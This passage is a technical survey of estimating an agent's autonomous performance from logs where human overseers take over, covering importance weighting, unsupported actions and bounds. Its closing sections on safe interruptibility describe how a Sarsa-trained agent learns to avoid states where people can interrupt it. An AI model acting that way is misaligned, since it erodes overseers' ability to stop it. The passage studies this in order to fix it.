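Multimodal behaviour, in which people choose between distinct alternatives, causes a different error. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions peaks at 0, straight ahead, where no human steers. If the overseer takes over half the time regardless of the proposal, and the agent usually steers straight with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correct weight for steering straight is 2.0. The fitted model gives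 1.67 because it assigns too much probability to humans steering straight, so the agent's collisions are underweighted. A mixture of Gaussians can represent both alternatives, but it has more parameters to fit, and takeover data is scarce.

Pooling data from several people creates the same kind of hidden dependence as pooling their gates. One person may always pass on the left and another on the right. The pooled policy has the correct frequencies at any single step, but the product of its probabilities is wrong for an episode that one person supervised throughout.

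Hanna and colleagues modelled continuous actions as a Gaussian, with a mean predicted by a neural network and a spread that was the same in every state. This suited their data, which came from neural network policies on simulated locomotion tasks, but it may not suit data from human operators.

### When the estimated policy beats the true one

A small example shows the advantage of an estimated μ over the true one. Suppose a log has 50 Longs and 50 visits to the kerb, and by chance contains 3 Pushes instead of the expected 4. The true weights give an estimate of (30 + 10.2 − 30) / 100 = 0.10. If we replace μ with the frequencies in this log, 0.06 and 0.94, the weights become 13.3 and 0.213 and the estimate is (30 + 10 − 40) / 100 = 0.0, which is exactly right. The estimate improves because the fitted weights correct for chance variation in the sample as well as for the overseer's effect on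 the data.

This fails when the log contains no Push, as happens in about 1.5% of logs with 50 kerb visits. The estimate is then about 0.4 with either set of weights. With the true weights, logs that have too many Pushes produce errors in the other direction, which offset this error on average. The fitted weights produce no such offsetting errors, so their average estimate is too high by about 0.006.

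Hanna and colleagues prove the general result for families of models that contain the true behaviour policy, and the guarantee of equal or lower variance holds only in the limit of large samples. Both conditions matter for takeover data. The estimator is biased in finite samples but converges to the right value. In their grid-world test, the gain also depended on fitting μ to the same episodes used for the evaluation. Fitting it to separate episodes gave larger errors than using the true μ, especially in small samples.

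Choosing a model is difficult because the one that best fits held-out actions may not give the best estimate of return. On one locomotion task, a network with two hidden layers had the lowest held-out loss, but a network with one hidden layer had about 25% less squared error in the value estimate. On another task, the estimated policy's improvement over the true μ was not statistically significant.

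*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* explains the gain. For a single decision, weighting by observed frequencies is algebraically the same as estimating the average reward of each action and then correcting that estimate with weights. Using the fitted denominator therefore includes a value estimate without a separate value model. The paper also bounds the finite-sample bias by a term that can grow exponentially with episode length. Long tasks with few logged episodes are the worst setting for a flexible model of μ, and they are common in robotics.

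### Variance, effective sample size and clipping

The weighted kerb estimate is unbiased, but it depends heavily on a few Pushes. One weighted return has a variance of 4.20, compared with 0.68 for an unsupervised episode's return, so it takes about 620 supervised episodes to match the precision of 100 unsupervised ones.

Effective sample size expresses this loss in a single number:

n_eff = (Σ W)² / Σ W².

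The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single episode dominates. For 100 typical kerb episodes it is 100² / 452 = 22. It differs from the ratio of variances because it ignores the rewards. It can also mislead badly. In a log with no Push, the remaining weights are fairly even and n_eff rises to 71, even though the log contains no evidence about the agent's most common action at the kerb.

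Longer episodes reduce the effective sample size much further. The average squared weight at one kerb is 0.8² / 0.08 + 0.2² / 0.92 = 8.04. If the robot met five such kerbs in a row, the average squared product would be 8.04⁵, or roughly 34,000, so 34,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of about one. Even with mild supervision, where the average squared weight is 1.05 per step, the average squared product reaches about 17,000 over an episode of 200 independent steps.

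Errors in μ compound in the same way. With the faulty gate of 0.8, the average weight at a kerb is 0.62 instead of 1, and the average product of the weights after five kerbs is 0.09. An appendix to *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the bias from a misestimated behaviour policy in terms of the estimate's relative error, and shows by example that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

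*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens, 2022) drops certain states from the product, which reduced variance and improved accuracy in all four test domains. Dropping a state is harmless if the choice of action there doesn't affect the return, as when an arm moves through empty space. Takeovers tend to happen in states where the choice does matter, so the largest weights often have to stay in the product.

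Clipping is a cruder approach that caps every weight at a chosen limit. With a cap of 5, the kerb estimate becomes (30 + 10 − 20) / 100 = 0.20, and the variance of one weighted return drops from 4.20 to 1.16. The cap reduces the estimate's mean squared error only in logs of fewer than about 76 episodes. In larger logs, the squared bias it adds is greater than the variance it removes from the estimate.

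Clipping biases the estimate in a way that makes the agent look safer than it is. The largest weights belong to actions that the agent favours and the overseer usually prevents. A competent overseer mostly prevents mistakes, so clipping gives too little weight to the agent's mistakes.

### Weights on state–action frequencies

Marginalised importance weighting avoids the long products. It compares how often each combination of state and action occurs when the agent acts alone with how often it occurs in the log:

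w(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / d_μ(s,a),

where d is the share of time steps, usually discounted, spent on that combination. In a row of five kerbs that the robot reaches whatever it did before, each Push has a weight of 10. The product weights go up to 10⁵.

These weights also correct for how often each state occurs. If the robot kept driving after a Push, roadway states would be ten times as common in autonomous episodes as in the log, so steps on the roadway would get a weight of 10 before any correction for the robot's actions there.

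The weights follow from a rule that arrivals must match visits. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state it as a condition that must hold for every suitable test function f:

average over the log of w(s,a) × [f(s,a) − γ f(s′,a′)] = (1 − γ) × average of f at the start.

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and a′ is an action drawn from π. The rule doesn't include the gate or the human policy. It requires only the logged transitions and the ability to draw actions from π, and the log may pool data from many versions of the agent. This makes the method attractive for takeover data, where μ is the hardest part to estimate accurately. The method still needs overlap and a logged state that contains whatever the overseer reacted to.

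In exchange, the weights become hard to estimate. A common method searches for weights that minimize the worst violation of the rule over a chosen set of test functions. If the set is too limited, wrong weights can still pass every test. Researchers also have no observed correct weights to use as labels, so they lack a standard held-out score for choosing between models.

Van der Laan and Kallus address this by correcting the weights after fitting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Similarly, weights are calibrated if, among all state–action pairs given the same weight, applying the arrivals rule once returns that weight on average. Their procedure stretches and compresses the fitted weights to meet this condition but never reverses their order. Clipping and rescaling are special cases of this adjustment, but the procedure learns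 the adjustment's shape from the data instead of using a hand-picked cap.

Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy, as the authors note. Giving every logged step a weight of 1 is perfectly calibrated by their definition but removes none of the takeover bias. The correction can help only if the initial weights rank the steps well, with those on the roadway above those on the pavement.

*Demystifying the Paradox* shows that making marginalised weights depend on more history raises their variance in large samples, because with the full history they become products again. More history has the opposite effect on ordinary weights. If the environment's response depends only on the state and action, there is no reason to make marginalised weights depend on the control mode.

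### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a value estimate and uses weights only to correct its errors. For one decision, with an estimated value q(s,a) for each action, it is the average of

Σ_b π(b|s) q(s,b) + w × [r − q(s,a)].

If q is correct, the bracketed term averages zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. The term also removes the errors in q if the weights are correct.

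In the kerb example, suppose q estimates Push at −0.5 instead of −1 but correctly estimates Wait at 1. The estimate of the agent's overall value is 0.20 with q alone, 0.21 with weighting alone using the faulty gate of 0.8, and 0.10 with the two combined. If either the gate or q were correct, the combined estimate would be 0.0. Its bias is proportional to the product of the two errors, so two moderately good models can give a good estimate.

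Over several steps, the same correction applies at each step, using the product of the weights up to that point. This reduces the variance, but the products still grow. Van der Laan and Kallus point out that marginalised weights can also be combined with a value estimate this way, which avoids the products.

The value estimate q must be for the agent acting alone. If we fit q to logged returns, it also includes the value of the overseer's rescues. The estimator's accuracy then depends entirely on the weights, so it is no longer doubly robust.

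Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, extend the idea from evaluating a policy to improving it. Their system stores the density of each action under the version of the policy that produced it. Their estimate of the policy gradient is doubly robust, meaning it is consistent if either the value function or the stored density is correct. An agent's software can store this density as it acts, but a person's joystick inputs have no recorded density, so human-controlled steps would still need a model to estimate it.

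### Policy gradients on human actions

A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Its basic update averages

∇ log π(a|s) × (return − baseline),

where ∇ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters and the baseline is a typical return in that state. The formula is correct only if the agent chose a. Feeding it human actions as though they were the agent's own produces several different errors.

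Suppose a single parameter controls the log-odds of Push at the kerb. The true gradient of the expected reward is −0.32, so the agent should push less. At g = 0.9, the average update from the uncorrected log is −0.75 with no baseline and −0.15 with the average logged reward, 0.84, as the baseline. With on-policy data a baseline changes only the noise, but here it changes the expected update by a factor of five. The direction can also be wrong. If Push and Wait both earned 1, the true gradient would be zero, but the uncorrected update without a baseline would be −0.72, moving the agent strongly towards Wait only because the overseer kept choosing it.

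The error is worse for the decision before the kerb. The true gradient for taking Short is −0.30, but the estimate from the uncorrected log is +0.06 because rescued episodes make Short look better than Long. The agent chose Short itself, so the action's one-step weight is 1 and a one-step correction changes nothing. The estimate has the correct sign only if the update also uses the weights of the later actions.

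Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, can conceal the problem. It divides an action's current probability by its probability when it was collected, and removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1. If the software fills in the old probability by evaluating the agent's network on the executed action, every human action starts with a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio then measures only how far the agent's policy has moved since collection, not how it differs from the human's, so the stored value has to be μ instead.

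### Language models trained on borrowed text

Researchers who train language models to reason now work with a similar mixture of data. Here an action is a token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the text so far. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If none of the answers is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Several research teams therefore add text from another source.

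Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, group one solution written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 with seven of the learner's own. Their formula for DeepSeek-R1's tokens divides the learner's probability of each token by DeepSeek-R1's. In practice they set the denominator to 1, because the two models split text into tokens differently and because this lets them use existing datasets without recomputing probabilities. *MOER* (2026) also sets the denominator to 1 and describes this as standard practice.

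A denominator of 1 is correct only for an expert that would always write exactly the recorded text. For any other expert it makes the ratio too small, especially where the expert could have continued in several ways. The ratio then equals the learner's probability of the token, so tokens with a low probability under the learner have almost no influence. Yan and colleagues observed that training mainly reinforced those of the expert's tokens that already had a high probability under the learner, and that the learner's output quickly lost variety.

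Their remedy replaces the ratio x with x / (x + 0.1). The resulting weights on ∇ log π are:

| Learner's probability of the token | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

This changes which tokens most affect the update, but it does not restore the missing denominator. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5 for the same model trained only on its own text. Without the reweighting, the early gain from using text from other sources faded. The scores are evidence that the heuristic is useful for training, but not that its gradient is unbiased.

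Borrowed text also changes the baseline. When the learner's seven answers fail and the borrowed one succeeds, the group average is 0.125, so each failed answer gets a negative signal it would not otherwise get. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the learner's own answers only with each other. Answers that mix in borrowed text get credit only if they beat the average of the learner's own answers, and the weight on that credit shrinks during training.

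*REX-RAG* (2025) studies the closest parallel to a takeover, in which a second policy inserts segments into a model's failing attempts to answer questions from retrieved documents. The paper's analysis finds that, without a correction for the mixture, the model's own tokens get too little weight and the inserted ones too much. The uncorrected kerb log has the same error, because it gives both actions weight 1 when Push should have 10 and Wait 0.217.

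In the preprint *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026) bound the bias of uncorrected guided gradients by the total-variation distance between the distributions of guided and unguided text. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of outputs. At the kerb it is 0.72, the takeover rate. They also conclude that guidance should fade as training proceeds, but their proof does not support this because it uses the same symbol for answer length and the number of training steps.

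The denominator of the importance weight is available when the reused text comes from the learner. *ExGRPO* (2025) replays successful answers from earlier versions of the model and divides by their probability under the version that wrote them. It also dampens large ratios, which lowers variance but adds a small bias. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025), the model answers difficult questions with a hint, so the correct denominator is the old model's probability of the answer given the hint.

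*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) tested that choice. Dividing by the old model's probability without the hint made training unstable. When the correct probability was used with PPO's usual clipping, training diverged after about 50 steps. A likely reason is that PPO's clipping range is centred on 1, which suits data from a policy close to the current one. The correct ratios for hinted text can start well outside that range, so clipping blocks some updates before the policy has changed.

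## When takeovers remove actions from the data

Importance weights can increase the influence of a rare action, but they cannot make up for an action that never appears in the log. If the overseer stops every Push at the kerb, the log lacks overlap, the condition that every action the target policy may take has a positive probability in the data.

### Weighting the kerb log at g = 1

At g = 1, every visit to the kerb ends in Wait. The agent alone would choose Wait on 20% of visits, so the weight of Wait is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2.

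| Path | Episodes per hundred | Weight | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 50 | 1 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Short, then Wait | 50 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| Short, then Push | 0 | 0.8 / 0, undefined | never observed | none |

The estimate is 40 / 100 = 0.4, but the autonomous value is 0.0. Self-normalised weighting gives 40 / 60 = 0.667, which is further off and no better than deleting the assisted episodes.

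No formula that uses only the log can reliably recover the agent's autonomous value. On a second road where a Push earns 1 instead of −1, that value would be 0.8. With this overseer, both roads produce identical logs, so any such formula gives the same answer for both and must be wrong for at least one.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) derives the bias for single decisions. It is minus the expected reward that the target policy would collect from the missing actions, here −(0.4 × (−1)) = 0.4. Ordinary weighting therefore treats every missing action as if it earned zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the error. Adding 1 to every return makes a Push earn 0 and the estimate exactly right, while subtracting 1 doubles the error to 0.8.

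The bias does more damage in training, because the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes actions missing from the data 60% of the time and these earn −1, its estimate leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and rises to −0.1, level with the good policy. The algorithm may then choose the bad policy even with unlimited data.

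### The average weight reveals the gap

The weights in the table average 0.6 instead of 1. The shortfall of 0.4 is the probability that the agent alone would take Short and then Push. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for single decisions in general, the expected average weight and the probability of taking a missing action add up to 1. For product weights over whole episodes, the shortfall is the probability that the agent would at some point take an action the log cannot contain.

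The check needs little data at g = 1, where the average weight has a standard error of only 0.04 in a log of 100 episodes. But a badly fitted gate can also cause a shortfall.

Near-zero probabilities are almost as bad as zero. At g = 0.99, a surviving Push has a weight of 100. Overlap holds and the expected average weight is 1, but about two thirds of logs with 100 episodes contain no Push at all. The average weight in those logs is about 0.6, the same as at g = 1, and a single Push would raise it to about 1.6. In a log this small, we cannot use the average weight to tell an overseer who always stops the robot from one who nearly always does.

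### States that disappear with the action

Stopping an action also removes the states it would have led to from the data. In the version of the kerb example where the robot drives on after a Push, the log at g = 1 contains no roadway states, so it cannot be used to assess how well the agent would handle them.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) illustrates the problem with a small example in which the data never include one state. The data cannot determine the value of any policy that might reach that state, but they can determine the value of a policy that never does, including the optimal policy if it avoids the state. In the kerb example, the log shows that taking Short and then Waiting earns 1.0, but the current agent's value remains unknown.

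More episodes under the same gate do not help. With 100 episodes at g = 1, the weighted estimate is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.02. A million episodes reduce the standard error to 0.0002 but leave the estimate at 0.4.

A gate slightly below 1 lets a few of these states into the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) studies how much can be learned from such thin data when a system runs continuously. Mehrabi and Wager take the share of time the target policy would spend in each state and divide it by that state's share of the log. Earlier theory required this ratio to stay below a fixed limit in every state. They allow large ratios as long as the probability that the ratio exceeds x falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+δ), for some δ above 0.

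Their estimator is doubly robust. It caps the estimated state ratios, and the cap rises with the number of logged steps, T, so the bias from clipping fades as the log grows. If the value and ratio estimates are accurate enough, the mean squared error falls at the usual rate of 1/T when δ is above 1, and more slowly, as T^(−2δ/(1+δ)), when δ is below 1.

The guaranteed value of δ depends on the gate and on how quickly the influence of the current state fades. If C is the largest one-step action weight, and that influence is multiplied by e^(−1/t₀) at each step, then δ = 1 / (t₀ ln C). At g = 0.9, C is 10, so the usual rate requires the influence to shrink more than tenfold per step. With t₀ = 5, it shrinks by only 18% per step, and the guaranteed rate is T^(−0.16). Halving the typical error could then take about 5,800 times as much data, instead of four times.

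This is a worst case, and a particular robot may be much easier to evaluate. No method can beat the slow rate on the hardest problems of this class, so the rate is not a weakness of the estimator. The theory also assumes that μ is known and depends only on the current state, which is rarely true of human takeovers. At g = 1, C is infinite and the guarantees no longer apply.

### The price of letting some actions through

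The most direct remedy is to let some proposed Pushes happen. Software should choose them at random, with a recorded probability. An overseer asked to let one Push in ten through might pick those that looked harmless, and the log would then make Pushes look safer than they are. Orseau and Armstrong build this kind of random draw into their agent by capping the probability that an interruption takes effect.

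For 1,000 visits to the kerb, the table gives the expected number of harmful Pushes and the standard error of the weighted estimate. The true value at the kerb is −0.6.

| Gate | Harmful Pushes | Weight of a Push | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.89 |

With a strict gate, the precision depends almost entirely on the number of Pushes, and the standard error is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of that number. Ten thousand visits at g = 0.99 produce about 80 Pushes and a standard error of 0.09, the same as 1,000 visits at g = 0.9. A stricter gate therefore spreads the harm from Pushes over more visits, but reaching a given precision still takes about the same total harm.

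Averaging the rewards of each action separately can require less data. Every Push at this kerb earns −1, so one Push would be enough to work out the agent's value there. But if a Push earned −3 or 1 with equal probability, the estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.57 after eight Pushes.

Letting very few actions through can make an estimate worse than letting none through. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that never taking an action causes a bounded bias, but the error of a weighted estimate can grow without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. With 1,000 visits to the kerb, the two errors are equal at a gate of about 0.99875, where one Push gets through on average. Above that, the g = 1 estimate has a smaller mean squared error, although it contains no information about pushing. Douglas and colleagues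 therefore restrict most of their analysis to data-collection policies that maintain overlap.

They also derive the best policy for collecting data when rewards are 0 or 1 and the target policy is known. This policy chooses each action in proportion to the target policy's probability times the square root of the action's average reward. In one of their examples, two actions pay off 90% and 10% of the time. The target policy takes the better action 10% of the time, while the best data-collection policy takes it 25% of the time. The data-collection policy therefore earns more, and its data also gives a more precise estimate of the target policy's average reward than data from the target policy itself.

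This result does not hold for failures with large penalties. For general rewards, the square root of the average squared reward replaces the square root of the average reward, so a large loss calls for as much sampling as an equally large gain. If a Push earned −3 instead of −1, the most precise way to evaluate the robot would be to Push on 92% of visits, more often than the agent does.

Randomising each step separately also gives little information about the states that follow a mistake. Suppose the robot makes a second mistake in the roadway with probability 0.8, and the software lets each mistake through with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 visits to the kerb, 80 lead to the roadway and only about 6 include both mistakes. If the software instead randomises once, at the kerb, whether to let the robot finish the episode alone, about 64 visits include both. Each of those visits has a weight of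 10 instead of 100, but the software also lets through ten times as many second mistakes.

### Evaluating a policy that stays within the data

If nobody can allow a Push, we can evaluate a policy that never makes one. The simplest way is to set the probability of every action missing from the data to zero and rescale the rest. At the kerb, the resulting policy always Waits, and its value is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. This estimate is valid for that policy, but not for the agent we trained.

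To deploy the restricted robot without the overseer, we would need a model of the gate that recognises every situation in which the overseer would have stopped the robot. Sachdeva and colleagues note a related computational burden, because after several rounds of training the deployed system has to consult every earlier data-collection policy to find out which actions it may take.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) uses a softer restriction for decisions about children on heart and lung support. Actions with too few logged examples keep their probability under the existing clinical policy. The remaining probability goes to the well-supported action with the highest estimated value. For a takeover log, the existing policy has to be μ, the combined behaviour of the robot and overseer. If we used π instead, the rule would preserve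 the robot's 80% chance of pushing because the log contains too few examples of it.

Sachdeva and colleagues also propose limiting the total probability that a policy may give to missing actions. They estimate this probability from the average weight, so the method needs neither a reward model nor access to the earlier policies. With a limit of 0.1, a robot that takes Short half the time could Push on at most 20% of its visits to the kerb. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the bias is then at most 0.1.

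In their experiments on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, this limit worked well, while ruling out all missing actions worked poorly, probably because the best actions were often among those ruled out. Doubly robust learning also performed well, but got worse when its reward model was given only some of the input features. All these experiments involved single decisions, so they don't show how well the limit works when a missing action leads to unseen states.

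### Bounds instead of a single estimate

We can also keep the original question and report a range of possible answers. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) divides the value into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not. For the kerb, the first part is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and the second is 0.4 times the reward of a Push. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the autonomous value is between 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.0 and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

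This range is as narrow as the data and the limits on returns allow. Its width is the missing probability times the range of possible returns, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and more data under the same gate will not reduce it. The true value of 0.0 is at the bottom because a Push has the worst possible result. Competent overseers mostly stop bad actions, so the true value will often be in the lower part of the range. An overseer's judgement of how bad the Push would have been could narrow the range, if we trust that judgement.

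For long tasks, such bounds can be almost uninformative. Suppose the robot has to pass five kerbs, and a Push at any of them takes it into states the log never covers. The chance that it stays in states the log covers is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so the bounds span nearly the full range of possible returns.

Bounds can still help us choose between policies. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a risk assessment used to advise judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. Its recommendations follow fixed rules, so the data contain no outcomes under a different recommendation in the same kind of case. The paper's method considers every outcome model that fits the data and chooses the policy whose worst-case outcome is best, which is a form of pessimism about unseen actions.

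In 1,891 cases, the results depended on the weight given to a new violent offence. When the weight was low enough, the method classified more people as lower risk than the existing rule did, but when it was high, the method kept the existing rule. On a takeover log, such a method would keep the overseer's decision wherever the data are not enough to justify changing it, even where the overseer was too cautious.

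### Smoothness across the takeover boundary

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. Suppose kerbs vary in height, and the overseer stops every Push at kerbs above 10 cm but allows the rest. Pushes at 10 cm earn −0.4 on average. If each extra centimetre changes the expected reward by at most 0.1, a Push at 13 cm must earn between −0.7 and −0.1 on average. At 20 cm, the bounds widen to −1 and 0.6, with the lower limit set at −1 because returns cannot fall below it.

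Khan and colleagues work out such bounds for a general limit L on how fast the expected outcome can change with distance. They also consider the assumption that outcomes change in only one direction. If higher kerbs never improve the outcome of a Push, the upper bound at 13 cm falls from −0.1 to −0.4.

The data can show that L is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough where actions are missing. Khan and colleagues turned a dataset of yeast proteins into a decision problem and removed all actions with a probability below 5%. With L at 1 or 2, the fitted outcomes in the covered region eventually broke the smoothness assumption and the method produced no bounds. With L at 3 or more, the bounds contained the true value, within a small tolerance, in at least 96.9% of samples of 10,000. But the safer assumption of L = 5 added little, because an observation then places no limit on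 another case that differs by just 0.2 in a single feature, when each feature ranges from 0 to 1.

Smoothness bounds are also hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions. The best possible mean squared error falls as n^(−2/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of observations and d the number of dimensions. With six joint positions as the state, halving the typical error takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the simple bounds from the range of returns.

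*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases where the logging policy takes different actions in nearly identical situations. Near 10 cm, the log contains both Pushes and Waits at almost the same height, so we can compare them. Extending the comparison to 20 cm requires another assumption, which takeovers make doubtful because overseers often step in where a small change has large consequences, such as the height at which the robot tips over instead of climbing the kerb.

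### Other logs, simulators and dynamics models

Another overseer's log may contain the missing actions. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) combines data from several domains to evaluate actions that the logging policy in one domain never takes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives different countries or hospitals as examples of such domains, and for takeovers they could be different overseers. Suppose two overseers each supervise 500 visits to the kerb. If one stops every Push and the other stops half of them, the combined log has about 200 Pushes. Combining the logs works only if the more lenient overseer didn't supervise the easier episodes, and if the log records whatever that overseer reacted to.

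A simulator can compute the missing results from physics instead of taking them from the log. A dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, can also provide them if its assumptions hold for actions missing from its training data. A model fitted only to the supervised log has no examples of a Push, so its prediction for one is an extrapolation. Sachdeva and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong kind of model can cause severe bias that is very difficult to diagnose.

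The resulting error is the missing probability times the error in the predicted reward. If a simulator predicts a reward of −0.5 for a Push instead of −1, the estimated autonomous value is 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.2. A doubly robust estimator that uses the same prediction also gives 0.2, even with a perfect model of the gate, because the log contains no Push to correct the prediction. The simulator may predict every logged Wait correctly and still make this error, so the only direct test is to compare its predictions with real Pushes.

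## Value learning without importance weights

Importance weights correct for how often each action appears in the log. A value function that scores each action separately doesn't need this correction for a single step. It holds one estimate for each state and action, and the frequency of an action only affects how quickly its estimate becomes accurate. The standard update after one logged step is

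Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where a is the executed action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is a small step size. The algorithm also has to supply a next action, a′.

The reward for carrying out Wait at the kerb is the same whether the robot or the overseer chose it. Few Pushes reach the log at g = 0.9, so the algorithm updates its estimate for Push less often, but that estimate still settles at −1. This result depends on the log containing everything the overseer reacted to. In the variant with cars that the robot's sensors miss, the estimate would settle at 1.

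With complete logs, the bias from takeovers enters a one-step update only through a′.

### Three choices of next action

Taking Short earns nothing by itself and leads to the kerb, so its estimated value is the value of whatever next action the algorithm assumes there. With accurate estimates for Push and Wait, the three common choices give different results:

| Next action in the target | Value of Short | Value of Long | Choice at the start | Autonomous value if the robot still pushes 80% of the time |
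|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executed action | 0.84 | 0.6 | Short | −0.6 |
| The agent's own action, drawn from π | −0.6 | 0.6 | Long | 0.6 |
| The best action | 1.0 | 0.6 | Short | −0.6 |

Only the second target estimates the autonomous value of the current agent. The third estimates what Short would be worth to an agent that always Waits, so it identifies the best policy but overestimates Short's value until the robot has learned to Wait. With the second target, the robot avoids Short until it proposes Push on fewer than 20% of visits, and then switches to Short.

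The first target credits the agent with the overseer's rescues, but in this example the error is temporary. All three algorithms learn that Wait is better than Push at the kerb. Once the robot acts on this, the takeovers stop and the value of Short rises to 1.0 under every target.

The error persists when takeovers continue no matter how well the agent behaves. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, the shutdowns depend on the rain rather than on the actions the robot proposes. The robot therefore keeps sorting boxes indoors if its target uses the executed next action, but goes outside if trained with either of the other targets.

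Neither target requires a model of the gate or the human policy. The algorithm draws a′ from π by running the agent's current network on the next state, so the log doesn't have to include the proposed action.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three components. An initiation function I gives the probability that an interruption should begin, which might depend on whether an operator has pressed a button or the robot is near a cliff. An interruption policy chooses the actions during the interruption. A cap θ, between 0 and 1, limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy otherwise. In the terms used here, θ × I is the gate and the interruption policy is the human policy. The gate can depend on the history but not on the proposed action.

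Their scheme treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in the environment. The warehouse log would record the shutdown as an action of the robot. An algorithm can then learn that shutting down earns no reward without learning a low value for going outside.

An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though it will never be interrupted again. More precisely, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there must be a schedule that raises θ towards 1 while the agent's own policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. The strong version requires the gap to the optimal value to shrink to zero, and the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time.

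Q-learning has this property because its estimates settle where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max_b Q(s′,b)],

and neither the gate nor the human policy appears in this equation. They affect which steps the algorithm sees, but not the values it converges to. Sarsa uses the executed next action. As its exploration fades, its estimates settle where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[g(s′) Σ_b π_H(b|s′) Q(s′,b) + (1 − g(s′)) max_b Q(s′,b)].

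Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show the effect of the extra term. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or keep moving and earn 1 per step. Moving takes it through a state where an interruption can force an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. The agent then avoids the state where people can interrupt it, although nobody explicitly penalized interruptions.

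The fix is to draw a′ from the agent's own policy instead of the log. Orseau and Armstrong call the result Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

### Why interruptions must stay below certainty

An agent that is always interrupted in some state never tries its own actions there, which is again the problem of missing actions. If the overseer stops every Push, the estimate for Push keeps its starting value. A starting value of 0 does no harm at the kerb because Wait earns 1, but with a starting value of 2, the robot would propose Push forever and Q-learning would value Short at 2.

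One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets θ to 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, while the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, interruptions take effect up to 99% of the time. In theory the agent still tries every action infinitely often, but with two actions and an overseer who tries to interrupt at every visit, the schedule guarantees an average of only about seven tries of each action in a million visits.

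### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt generalise this framework. Their modified-action process is an ordinary reinforcement learning task plus a function that gives the probability of each executed action, based on the current state and the agent's entire policy. The gate can therefore depend on the proposed action, as it does at the kerb, or on what the agent would do in other states.

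One paper compares four algorithms. In their bootstrapped targets, Q-learning uses the best next action, virtual Sarsa uses one sampled from the agent's policy, and empirical Sarsa uses the one that was executed. Evolution strategies have no bootstrapped target because they try many variations of a policy and keep those that collect the most reward.

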